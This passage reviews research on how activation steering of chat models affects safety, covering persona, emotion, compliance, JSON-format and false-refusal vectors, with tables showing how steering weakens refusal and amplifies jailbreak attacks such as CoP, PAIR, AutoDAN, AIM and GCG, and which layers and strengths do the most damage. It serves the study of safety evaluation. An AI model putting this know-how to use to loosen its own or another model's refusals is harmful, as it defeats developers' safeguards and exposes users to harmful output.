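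Subtracting antisocial traits had a stronger effect than adding prosocial ones, even though adding the altruistic vector and subtracting the selfish one should mean much the same thing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the form of the questions used to make the vectors mattered, because "yes" meant a kind user in the questions for one vector and "no" did in the questions for the other. They also found that, after they subtracted the selfish vector, the model tended to interpret requests as having innocent motives. For example, it interpreted a request for misinformation as part of planning a thought experiment.

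The measurements are rougher than in later work. The judge counted willingness to answer as a failure, even if the answer contained nothing harmful, and about 10% of the reworded requests were no longer harmful. Human raters agreed only moderately about which answers to count (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Other research from 2024 suggests that personas don't control refusal better than refusal vectors do. Removing Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, which came from real harmful and harmless requests, stopped most refusals. The refusal vector in *Who's asking?* came from questions about whether the model saw fit to respond. It resembled the vector for fulfilling requests, the opposite behavior, at every layer, so it probably captured much more about the question format than about refusal. The broader finding has held up that a vector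 for a personal trait can change refusal even when the trait isn't described in terms of refusal.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are contrastive vectors produced largely automatically from a description of a trait such as sycophancy or hallucination. Developers can suppress the trait by subtracting its vector while the model runs. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. The vector is meant to supply the trait during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't have to learn it from the training data.

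No published study seems to have directly measured refusal while these sycophancy and hallucination vectors were applied at run time. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They applied both preventative and run-time steering to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but tested refusal only after preventative steering. For run-time steering, they measured only trait strength and text coherence.

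Their results for preventative steering again differ by trait. Models fine-tuned on hallucinated answers without a vector gave harmful answers to 61% to 91% of HarmBench requests. With the hallucination vector at its highest strength during training, the rates were 22% for Llama and 4% and 6% for the two Qwen models. The fine-tuning data had apparently damaged refusal, and the vector prevented most of the damage. This doesn't mean that the vector would make a model with intact refusal safer.

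The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, harmful answers to HarmBench requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench rate began and ended at 48%, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. For any one model and trait, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across the steering strengths, and Tang and colleagues conclude that stable ability scores are not evidence that a model is still safe.

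In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) measured refusal while steering models at run time with a vector they had built for a compliant personality. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the steered answers were real compliance, while 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, and its rate of real compliance rose from 5.1% to 30.0%.

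A compliant personality is nearly the opposite of a refusing one, and the questions used to build the vector even included a request for information with "no warnings or caveats", so the loss of refusal is hardly a side effect. Zhong and Li also built vectors for eight other traits, including nurturing, patient and diplomatic, which would have been a better test of whether steering a trait weakens refusal. They used those vectors to study hostility, emotional attunement and coherence, but ran the refusal tests only with the compliant vector.

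### Emotion and sentiment

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) directly measured how steering emotion affects refusal. They built a contrastive vector for each of 27 emotions by comparing texts that people had labeled with that emotion to neutral texts. They then reduced the 27 vectors to two directions that psychologists use to describe feelings, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited).

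Adding arousal weakened refusal, and subtracting it strengthened refusal. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench requests. The last column is the total probability the model assigns to starting its answer with a word typical of a refusal.

| Arousal steering strength | Refusal rate | Probability of a refusal word first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
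| 0 | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| +0.10 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 65.4% |

At +0.45 the refusal rate fell to 5%, but 29% to 71% of the arousal-steered outputs, depending on the test, were no longer normal text. At strengths up to 0.20, fewer than 2% were abnormal, and the model followed instructions almost as well as without steering. The loss of refusal in that range was modest. Qwen3-14B gives clearer evidence of a larger effect, because its refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 67.0% at the highest strength with less than 1% abnormal output.

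These figures count refusals, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. They do show that the direction matters. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama with nine random directions, the refusal rate stayed within 2 to 3 points of its normal value, while the effect of arousal was many times larger. The random-direction result is compatible with the average of 4.6% harmful answers that Korznikov and colleagues found for random vectors, since an effect of that size would barely show among nine directions.

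Steering toward calmness also had a drawback, because it increased refusals of harmless requests. At −0.45, refusals rose from 8% to 86% on XSTest and from 20% to 86% on OKTest, another test of exaggerated refusal. Steering valence, the closest equivalent to positive or negative sentiment, had less predictable effects. Steering toward unpleasant feelings raised refusals on XSTest from 8% to 55%, and steering toward pleasant ones lowered them to 2%, but the other two test sets didn't show the same consistent pattern. Developers therefore have little basis for predicting how making a chatbot more cheerful will affect refusal, but they have reason to test refusal if they make it more excited.

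Sun and colleagues explain the effect by how steering changes the probability of individual words. Words that open refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", lie toward the unpleasant end of one direction and the calm end of the other, while words that open helpful answers lie toward the pleasant end. Steering toward excitement makes the refusal words less probable, and a model that doesn't begin with a refusal often complies. They leave open whether steering also affects refusal in other ways.

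Emotional wording in the prompt doesn't seem to weaken refusal the way steering does. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added sentences about the user's feelings to otherwise identical requests. Llama-3.1-8B's false refusal rate rose from 17.2% to 21.4%, and it gave no harmful answers with or without these sentences. When they steered the model with a random direction, it complied with 7.7% of the harmful requests. This gives a little independent support to the findings of Korznikov and colleagues, though it comes from one experiment on emotional requests.

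### Vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

The highest rates of harmful answers across several model families come from a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model that developers fine-tune on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can do the same. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code and computed

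v = (mean of h in the fine-tuned model) − (mean of h in the original model)

for the same 6,000 programming prompts. They then added v, at a strength of 3, to several layers of the original model, which had never seen the insecure code. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that got a harmful and coherent answer.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
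| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The steered models did worse than the fine-tuned ones in every case, probably because steering at a strength of 3 exaggerates the change that training made. At a strength of 1, which adds the average change at its natural size, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests. The exact rates are uncertain, since the paper reports 23.3% for this model at a strength of 3 in its main results but 12.8% in its comparison of strengths.

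The experiment also tests models only with direct harmful requests, so it measures loss of refusal, which is narrower than its title suggests. Researchers first identified emergent misalignment in answers to open-ended questions, from models that could still refuse direct requests for harm.

These rates are of little use to a developer with a harmless vector, because the vector tested comes from a model trained on unsafe examples. The subtraction keeps whatever that training changed, including any damage to refusal, and adding the vector to a model with intact refusal transfers the damage. Cao and colleagues found that vectors from fine-tuning on secure code didn't increase harmful answers to a comparable degree, and they state that their result doesn't extend to arbitrary directions. The result does apply to a developer who takes a steering vector from somebody else's fine-tuned model without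 knowing what was in the training data.

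## Does steering for helpfulness or output format make jailbreaks easier?

Steering for helpfulness or output format made jailbreaks easier in all nine chat models that two research groups tested. Without a jailbreak, some of these models still refused harmful requests almost as reliably as before, so a developer who didn't test jailbreaks would have missed the change.

### How the vectors were built

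Xiong and colleagues study a common commercial situation in which a developer adds a steering vector to make a product more useful and leaves it on for every user. The attacker is one of those users and can't see the model's activations, change the vector or switch it off. The attacker can only send text, read the answer and try again with different wording.

One of their vectors makes the model more compliant. To build it, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request to punctuate a sentence, with two short responses, one that agrees to help and one that refuses. They recorded the activations for both versions and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the activations varied most. This direction mainly separates refusing from complying. They added it at nine layers, pointing toward compliance, with a strength of 1.3.

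Lee and colleagues published this procedure in 2025 as part of conditional steering, which applies a vector only when the prompt meets a chosen condition. Xiong and colleagues left out the condition and steered on every prompt.

For the JSON vector, they used 400 queries from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. One pair was "List 3 fruits" and "List 3 fruits in JSON format". They scaled the resulting contrastive vector to length 1, which gives the direction u. Following a method by Stolfo and colleagues (2025), they then calculated a separate strength c for every token:

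c = z̄ − ⟨h, u⟩

⟨h, u⟩ measures how far the activation h already extends along u, and z̄ is the average of ⟨h, u⟩ over the prompts that ask for JSON. Steering therefore moves each token's activation as far along u as a real JSON instruction typically moves that of a prompt's last token. The researchers steer at only one layer, which they chose because it gave the most valid JSON.

The models' behavior changed in the intended direction with both vectors. With compliance steering, refusals of 100 harmless prompts fell from 9 to 6 for Llama-2-7B, from 2 to 0 for Llama-3-8B, and from 18 to 1 for Gemma 7B. Only Gemma had many false refusals to remove, and the drops for the two Llama models are small enough to be due to chance. With JSON steering, the share of valid JSON answers rose from 61% to 74% for Llama-2-7B, from 63% to 69% for Llama-3-8B, and from 69% to 81% for Gemma 7B.

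### Results on 400 harmful requests

Xiong and colleagues tested each model on 400 HarmBench requests, both unmodified and under an automated attack called Composition-of-Principles (CoP). CoP, which three of the researchers helped develop, combines several persuasion techniques and keeps revising the request based on the model's answers. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

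| Model | Plain, unsteered | Plain, compliance | Plain, JSON | CoP, unsteered | CoP, compliance | CoP, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 16% | 11.5% | 77% | 94.25% | 88.75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 38.5% | 20% | 71% | 81.25% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% | 71% | 93.5% | 90.25% |

The compliance and JSON steering vectors both made every model less safe, with and without the attack. Compliance steering had the worst tradeoff in Llama-3-8B, which refused two fewer harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 146 more of the 400 harmful requests. JSON steering reduced safety less, but it still raised the number of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B from 0 to 46.

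Without steering, CoP already succeeded on 77% of requests against Llama-2-7B. Compliance steering raised this to about 94% (rounded up to 95% in the paper's text), so CoP succeeded on about three quarters of the requests where it had previously failed. With JSON steering, it succeeded on about half of them.

The safest reading of these results is that steering and the CoP attack each make harmful answers more likely, and that together they do more than either alone. The results don't show that steering has a larger effect under attack, although the paper describes it as a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. Compliance steering added an average of 25 percentage points on plain requests and 17 under CoP. JSON steering added about 14 points on plain requests and 13 under CoP. The attack left little room for a further rise, so the true interaction could be stronger than these averages suggest.

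Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its introduction mentions success rates of nearly 99%, but no result table shows a rate above 94.25%. For Llama-3-8B with compliance steering and CoP, the main results give 81.25%, while a later comparison with a safety-aware vector gives 93%. The effect has the same direction in both, but its size under attack is uncertain.

### What the tests with 50 requests can support

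To see whether the effect depended on CoP, Xiong and colleagues tried two other automated attacks on Llama-2-7B. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) rewrites one request repeatedly, using the model's answers as feedback. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) explores several rewordings at once and drops the less promising ones. These tests used only 50 requests:

| Attack | Unsteered | Compliance steering | JSON steering |
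|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| TAP | 10 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 13 of 50 |

The paper reports that compliance steering doubled PAIR's success rate from 10% to 20%, which is five more successes out of 50 requests. If the true success rate were 15% in both conditions, two sets of 50 requests would still differ by at least five successes about one time in five. The increases for JSON steering are only two and three successes.

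All four changes are increases, as expected from the CoP results. They give some support to the idea that steering helps different kinds of attack, but they aren't enough to establish how much it helps, or that compliance steering is worse than JSON steering under these two attacks.

Another small test used a variant of Llama-3-8B with extra training against harmful output and the more recently trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Without steering, neither model gave a harmful answer to any of 50 plain requests. With compliance steering, the Llama variant gave one and GPT-OSS gave three. Under CoP, steering raised the attack's success rate from 52% to 70% for the Llama variant and from 62% to 84% for GPT-OSS. Unlike in the main experiment, the damage looks larger under attack. The JSON vector wasn't tested because the software for JSON steering didn't support these models.

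### Why JSON steering is the cleaner evidence

A compliance vector is meant to reduce refusal. It also reduces refusal of harmful requests, which is undesirable but not very surprising, because the examples used to build it contrast refusing with complying and include no harmful requests that the model should still refuse. As a result, the vector does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Xiong and colleagues reach the same conclusion and describe the vector as broadly suppressing refusal.

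The way they chose the steering strength makes the result harder to interpret. They tried several strengths on Llama-3-8B and looked for one that kept answers to harmless questions good and refusals low, but they measured refusals on 100 harmful questions from SorryBench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. A strength chosen partly because it lowers refusal of harmful questions will naturally lower refusal on HarmBench too. A developer who wanted to keep the model safe would have chosen the strength differently.

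The JSON vector has neither problem, since every step in making it aimed only at better formatting. Its examples differ only in whether they ask for a format, and the researchers chose its layer by counting valid JSON outputs. They based its strength on the activations that real JSON instructions produce, so unusually strong steering is unlikely to explain the damage.

*OPIUM* (2026), which proposes a way to clean steering vectors, treats this result as the same phenomenon that Korznikov and colleagues observed with SAE features. But the JSON vector may have a more specific effect. It led Llama-3-8B to give harmful answers to 20% of plain requests, while random vectors and SAE features averaged 4.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The two experiments used different models, requests and judges, so settling the question would require a test with random vectors of the same length as the JSON vector. The JSON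 vector might have a larger effect because an answer that begins as a JSON object can't also begin with an apology.

The evidence from SorryBench is weaker. Xiong and colleagues measured refusal there with two classifiers:

| Model | Classifier | Unsteered | Compliance | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | RoBERTa | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B | Mistral | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | RoBERTa | 25% | 11% | 23% |
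| Llama-3-8B | Mistral | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | RoBERTa | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Mistral | 90% | 68% | 85% |

Refusal fell in every case, but JSON steering lowered it by only 3 to 5 points as measured by the Mistral classifier. For unsteered Llama-3-8B, the Mistral classifier counted refusals to 86% of the harmful requests and RoBERTa only 25%, apparently because RoBERTa missed most of this model's refusals. The refusal counts for harmless prompts also come from RoBERTa, so the unsteered model may have refused more than 2% of those, and compliance steering may have helped it more than the paper reports.

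A different format vector also made most attacks easier. Li and Kasneci built one for concise answers and tested it on Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 1. The share of harmful answers rose by 2.2 percentage points on plain requests. It rose by 26.1 points under AutoDAN, a program that searches for readable jailbreak prompts, and by 22 points under AIM, a template that asks the model to play an amoral character. It fell by 20.9 points under GCG, which adds a string of characters found by automated search. Such strings depend on small details of a model's activations, which steering may have disrupted. Across plain requests and six attacks, the average rise was 8 points, with almost no change in false refusals.

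### Reducing false refusals without losing real ones

Goyal and Daumé tested more careful versions of the compliance vector, meant to reduce only false refusals. They presented the work at the 2026 meeting of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

They ask whether steering changes only the behavior it is meant to change, a property they call specificity, and test it in three ways:

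- General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive. They measured fluency, MMLU scores and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- Control specificity means that closely related behavior survives. In this case, the model should still refuse plain harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that this related behavior also survives when conditions change, so that the model is no easier to jailbreak than before.

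For each measure m, they calculated the change

Δ = m(steered model) − m(unsteered model)

so a negative number means that steering made something worse. Their review of twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks found that most checked only general specificity, if that, and none tested robust specificity.

The experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, with five ways of reducing false refusals:

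- Difference in means is the usual contrastive vector.
- A linear probe trains a simple classifier to tell two sets of activations apart and uses its weights as the steering direction.
- A supervised steering vector (SSV) results from training the vector itself to make the desired answers more probable.
- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector.
- Partial orthogonalization (PartialOR) computes one direction for false refusal and another for real refusal. It takes out of the false-refusal direction some of what the two share, then removes the remaining direction from the model's activations.

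The researchers built the vectors by contrasting helpful answers to harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, with refusals of the dangerous-sounding ones. In the main version, they also added refusals of truly harmful requests to the desired examples, so that the vectors would preserve those refusals. They steered only one layer and one token position, to disturb the model as little as possible. They chose the strength that produced the largest gap between compliance with harmless-but-suspicious requests and compliance with harmful ones, which is nearly the opposite of how Xiong and colleagues chose the strength of their compliance vector.

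To test robustness, they combined each of 25 jailbreak prefixes collected from real users with each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 prompts. They used the same prefixes on the steered and unsteered models, so this is a milder attack than one that adapts to the steered model's answers.

### Refusal held, but jailbreak resistance did not

Steering made all four models more willing to answer suspicious-sounding requests like those used to build the vectors. It mostly preserved their general abilities. The clear exception was the supervised vector on Qwen2.5-7B, which cut the MMLU score from 62% to 33% and badly damaged fluency.

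The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The second column gives the share of harmless requests the model answered in the hard part of OR-Bench, a separate test of false refusal. The other columns give the share of harmful answers, as judged by Llama Guard 2. Goyal and Daumé report the share of safe answers, so the harmful shares are 100% minus their figures.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreak prompts |
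|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 3% | 45% |
| Difference in means | 58% | 7% | 73% |
| Linear probe | 75% | 13% | 75% |
| Supervised vector | 22% | 2% | 64% |
| ReFT-r1 | 48% | 6% | 68% |
| PartialOR | 100% | 6% | 70% |

On plain requests, four of the five methods changed the rate of harmful answers by no more than four percentage points. With jailbreak prompts, all five reduced the share of safe answers, from 55% to between 25% and 36%, a loss of 19 to 30 percentage points. The paper describes this as a 35% to 55% drop in jailbreak robustness, measured relative to the original share.

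The other three models showed the same pattern with smaller losses. Safe answers to jailbreak prompts fell by 5 to 18 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 8 to 15 on Llama-3.2-3B, and 10 to 16 on Gemma-2-2B. The 5-point drop, for the supervised vector on Qwen, was not statistically significant.

The abstract says that all the methods reduced over-refusal without harming refusal of harmful requests, which slightly overstates the results. The linear probe raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 3% to 13% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.2-3B, three methods raised it by 7 or 8 percentage points. A developer with a strict safety standard might well have noticed these changes and rejected the vectors.

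Goyal and Daumé also observe that the methods that most reduced false refusals often reduced robustness the most, though there were exceptions. On Llama-3.1-8B, PartialOR made the model answer every harmless request in the OR-Bench test, yet reduced robustness less than the linear probe did. The supervised vector made the model refuse more of those harmless requests and also made jailbreaks easier.

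Adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples clearly helped only one of the four vector methods, the supervised vector. Across the four, the loss of robustness on Llama-3.1-8B went from 27 to 32 points without these refusals to 19 to 30 points with them. The supervised vector was also the one that failed to reduce false refusals on OR-Bench, so it may have gained some safety by making the model less compliant in general. The added examples were all plain requests, so they could help a vector preserve refusal of plain requests without helping it preserve refusal of jailbreak prompts.

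### Why jailbreak prompts get through

Goyal and Daumé attribute the gap to where different kinds of prompts lie in the model's activation space. They took activations at the last prompt token from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and projected them onto the two dimensions with the most variation. Plain harmful requests lay apart from harmless ones, but the same requests with a jailbreak prefix lay much closer to them.

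A steering vector that increases compliance with harmless requests can also increase compliance with disguised harmful ones, because the two kinds of prompt have similar activations and the vector moves both toward compliance. The activations of undisguised harmful requests start farther from compliance, so the model often still refuses them after the same steering.

The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove that the overlap causes the loss of robustness. The plot shows only two dimensions of a space with thousands, and prompts that overlap in those two may be easy to separate in others. The evidence would be stronger if steering most increased the success of the jailbreak prompts whose activations lay closest to those of harmless requests.

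In their second case study, which is unrelated to refusal, Goyal and Daumé steered the same four models to trust the text they were given. Language models sometimes ignore such text and answer from memory, which Goyal and Daumé call a faithfulness hallucination. In one example, the model is asked who won the 1994 college basketball championship in the United States. The supplied text names the Duke Blue Devils, so a faithful model should answer Duke, even though the Arkansas Razorbacks actually won.

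Steering worked as intended, raising accuracy on such questions from 35% to between 52% and 57% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the model received no text, it answered from memory about as well as before. However, when the text was on a related topic but didn't answer the question, such as a sentence about the 1996 championship, accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

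The steered models became more likely to use any text in the prompt, whether or not it was relevant. Similarly, in the refusal results, models became more willing to answer both harmless requests and disguised harmful ones. In both cases, the vector changed a broad tendency, and the standard test did not reveal the harm because it used only prompts on which the models behaved the same with and without steering.

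### Plain requests compared with jailbreak prompts

Tests on plain requests reveal more in some studies than in others. Li and Kasneci provide the most detailed comparison. They measured how much harm their vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness did before they corrected them, both on plain requests and under six attacks: prefix injection, refusal suppression, AIM, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR.

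The table compares their results with those of the other two studies, giving the change in the share of harmful answers in percentage points. Ranges for Goyal and Daumé cover their five methods. Ranges for Li and Kasneci cover the six attacks, with each attack's result averaged over the three traits at a strength of 1.5.

| Study and steering aim | Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
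| Xiong and colleagues, compliance | Llama-3-8B | +36.5 | +10.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues, JSON | Llama-2-7B | +11.5 | +11.8 |
| Goyal and Daumé, fewer false refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | −1 to +10 | +19 to +30 |
| Goyal and Daumé, fewer false refusals | Gemma-2-2B | −4 | +10 to +16 |
| Li and Kasneci, traits | Qwen2.5-7B | +2.0 | +6.2 to +27.3 |
| Li and Kasneci, traits | Qwen2.5-14B | +5.2 | +12.1 to +47.7 |
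| Li and Kasneci, traits | Llama-3.1-8B | +24.4 | +13.8 to +36.7 |

Testing with only plain requests misses most of the damage in some models but not others. On Qwen2.5-14B, Li and Kasneci's vectors added 5.2 points on plain requests and 47.7 under AutoDAN. The audit of nine traits by Li and colleagues found a similar gap in the larger Qwen models. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the increase on plain requests was 24.4 points, larger than the increase under three of the six attacks, so even a basic safety test of that steered model would have revealed the problem.

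The size of the rise also depends on the attack. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was only 12.1 points under PAIR, about a quarter of the rise under AutoDAN, so a developer who tested with only one attack could have badly underestimated the damage.

Two of the studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and got quite different results on plain requests, so the model alone doesn't determine whether testing on plain requests is enough. Goyal and Daumé chose their steering strength to preserve refusal of plain harmful requests, and it mostly did. Li and Kasneci's figure comes from the highest strength they tested. At a strength of 0.5, their vectors added only 0.4 points for the same model on plain requests and at most 6 points under any attack.

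## Which models, layers and steering strengths are most affected?

In the one experiment that compared layers, steering near the middle of the model weakened refusal most. Stronger steering usually weakens safety behavior more, until the answers stop making sense. Larger models may be more sensitive than smaller ones, but the evidence is limited and comes mostly from one model family.

### Layers

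Korznikov and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on a single JailbreakBench request, for a bomb-making tutorial. They steered the model with random vectors at layers 10, 16 and 21 of 32 (about a third, half and two thirds of its depth). The model complied most often when steered at layer 16, and the rate dropped sharply at late layers. They scaled the vectors to the average activation length at each layer, so steering was as strong relative to the activations at late layers as at early ones.

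Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the model determines whether to refuse in its early and middle layers, so steering there interferes with the decision as it forms. A simpler explanation may be that a vector added at layer 16 affects 16 more layers, while one added at layer 21 affects only 11 and so has less influence on everything the model does. Measuring how steering at each layer affects an unrelated ability would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also used only one model and one request. The most effective strength differed between layers, so the layers might rank differently at another strength.

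Other researchers mostly chose the layer where steering best produced the intended behavior. Li and colleagues used layers between 44% and 75% of the way through their six models. Li and Kasneci chose layer 13 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 18 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B and 30 of 48 for Qwen2.5-14B, because adding and subtracting a vector had the most balanced effects there. Xiong and colleagues chose the layer where their JSON vector produced the most valid JSON. Only Goyal and Daumé took safety into account, choosing where to steer by balancing fewer false refusals against continued refusal of harmful requests.

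These choices make the results realistic, because a developer would probably choose a layer in the same way. But they don't show which layer would be safest for a useful vector. Moving to another layer might not help much, because Li and colleagues found that the refusal direction was most prominent in the same range of layers where their trait vectors worked best. A developer who avoided those layers might lose much of the intended effect.

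### Strength

Korznikov and colleagues used the same bomb request to test strengths from 0.25 to 2 times the average activation length, with 1,000 random vectors per model. Falcon3-7B's compliance rate peaked at 3% with a strength of 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B needed much stronger steering and reached 18% at 2.0, the highest strength tested, so its compliance may peak at a higher strength.

The rate can rise and then fall because it depends on two things:

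harmful rate = (share of answers that make sense) × (share of those answers that are harmful)

Stronger steering usually makes a larger share of the coherent answers harmful, but it eventually makes fewer answers coherent. Suppose that at moderate strength 95% of answers are coherent and 4% of those are harmful, so 3.8% of all answers are harmful. With stronger steering, 60% might be coherent and 15% of those harmful, for an overall rate of 9%. With very strong steering, the shares might be 10% and 30%, for an overall rate of only 3%. Refusal would be weakest in the last case, even though the overall harmful rate would be lowest. Korznikov and colleagues report the harmful rate among all answers, whereas Li and colleagues exclude incoherent answers and report the rate among the rest.

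Most of the highest compliance rates come from strengths that a developer would avoid. Falcon's rate peaked at a strength just above the range where its MMLU score barely fell (up to 0.5, as for Qwen2.5), and Llama reached 18% at a strength far above its limit of 0.75. Within Llama's range, steering with SAE features made it comply with the bomb request 0.2% of the time at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. That is less than the average over all 100 requests, which was 4.6% at 0.75. The single-request results are therefore a better guide to how compliance changes with strength than to how often a model complies with harmful requests in general.

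The effect of a contrastive vector can rise sharply as steering strength increases. When Li and Kasneci added a corrigibility vector to Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers to plain requests rose by 0.7 percentage points at a strength of 0.5, 16.1 at 1.0 and 43.7 at 1.5. Under the AIM template, the increases at the same strengths were 0, 1.5 and 40.2 points. A developer who tested this vector against AIM at 1.0 would have had little warning of the jump at 1.5.

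Qwen2.5-14B changed more gradually but started at a lower strength. Averaged over three traits, its attack success rate under AIM rose by 17.5 points at a strength of 0.5, 33.4 at 1.0 and 45.5 at 1.5. A strength that hardly affects one model can therefore weaken safety behavior in another, at least when researchers measure strength in multiples of the vector's length.

### Adding or subtracting the vector

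Li and Kasneci also compared adding a vector with subtracting it. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of harmful answers, averaged over corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness.

| Prompt type | Qwen2.5-7B, −1.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, +1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B, −1.5 | Qwen2.5-14B, +1.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, −1.5 | Llama-3.1-8B, +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.3 | +5.2 | −0.3 | +24.4 |
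| Prefix injection | −0.4 | +13.8 | −0.7 | +14.2 | +4.2 | +21.5 |
| Refusal suppression | −17.0 | +27.3 | −8.9 | +33.0 | +13.2 | +36.7 |
| AIM | −18.4 | +20.2 | −15.6 | +45.5 | +19.0 | +13.8 |
| GCG | −27.1 | +6.2 | −12.2 | +21.2 | −0.3 | +24.7 |
| AutoDAN | −17.1 | +19.6 | −0.7 | +47.7 | +23.6 | +29.9 |
| PAIR | −0.7 | +10.1 | −1.5 | +12.1 | +3.5 | +16.4 |

When the two Qwen models became less safe, it was almost always because the researchers had added the vectors. Subtracting them usually made these models harder to jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B became less safe with both adding and subtracting, although subtracting had little effect on plain requests or under GCG. At a strength of −0.5, Llama's average attack success rate (ASR) rose by no more than 1.9 points under any attack, so the damage from subtracting appeared only with stronger steering.

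Part of the difference may come from how often the models gave harmful answers without steering. Llama did so on an average of 1.5% of prompts across the seven prompt types, compared with 24.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama's rate had almost no room to fall, which can explain why subtracting didn't make it safer, but not why its ASR rose by 23.6 points under AutoDAN.

Half the difference between the results for the two signs is the part of the effect that reverses with the sign, and half their sum is the part that doesn't. For Qwen2.5-7B with refusal suppression, these parts are about 22 and 5 points, so the effect depends mostly on the sign. For Llama under AutoDAN, they are about 3 and 27 points, so steering did roughly the same damage with either sign. Random vectors must have the same effect with either sign on average, because the opposite of a random direction is also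 a random direction.

Subtracting the power-seeking vector, which a careful developer might well want to do, made Llama easier to jailbreak than adding it did. Subtracting it at a strength of 1.5 raised ASR by an average of 12.7 points across the seven prompt types, while adding it raised ASR by 7.6. The gap was largest under AIM, where subtracting raised ASR by 33.6 points and adding had no effect.

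### Model size

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. Without steering, the larger Qwen2.5 models had a lower attack success rate than the smaller ones, but steering changed their rate more. The averages clearly support this conclusion for only one of the three prompt types, refusal suppression, where the average change grew steadily with model size. With prefix injection, the 14B model changed most, and the 32B model changed slightly less than the 7B model. On plain requests, the 32B model changed least.

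The choice of layer could explain some of this. Li and colleagues steered the 14B model at 63% of its depth, the 7B model at 68%, the 32B model at 72% and the 3B model at 75%. The changes under prefix injection shrink in the same order. Late layers were less sensitive in the experiment on Llama, so the 3B model may have changed so little partly because the researchers steered it at a later layer. This is only a possibility, since four models would fall into this order by chance one time in 24 and the results for refusal suppression don't follow it. But because the steering depth also differed between models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

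Li and Kasneci's comparison is cleaner because they steered Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B at almost the same relative depth. At a strength of 1, the average ASR rose from 24.5% to 35.0% for the 7B model and from 9.0% to 26.8% for the 14B model. The larger model changed more but still gave fewer harmful answers, though steering narrowed the ASR gap between the models from 15.5 to 8.2 percentage points.

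Of the Llama models that Goyal and Daumé tested, by contrast, the smaller was both safer before steering and less affected by it. With jailbreak prompts, 92% of the unsteered Llama-3.2-3B's answers were safe, compared with 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, and steering lowered the 3B model's percentage by only about half as many points as the 8B model's. However, the two models belong to different releases and may have had different safety training.

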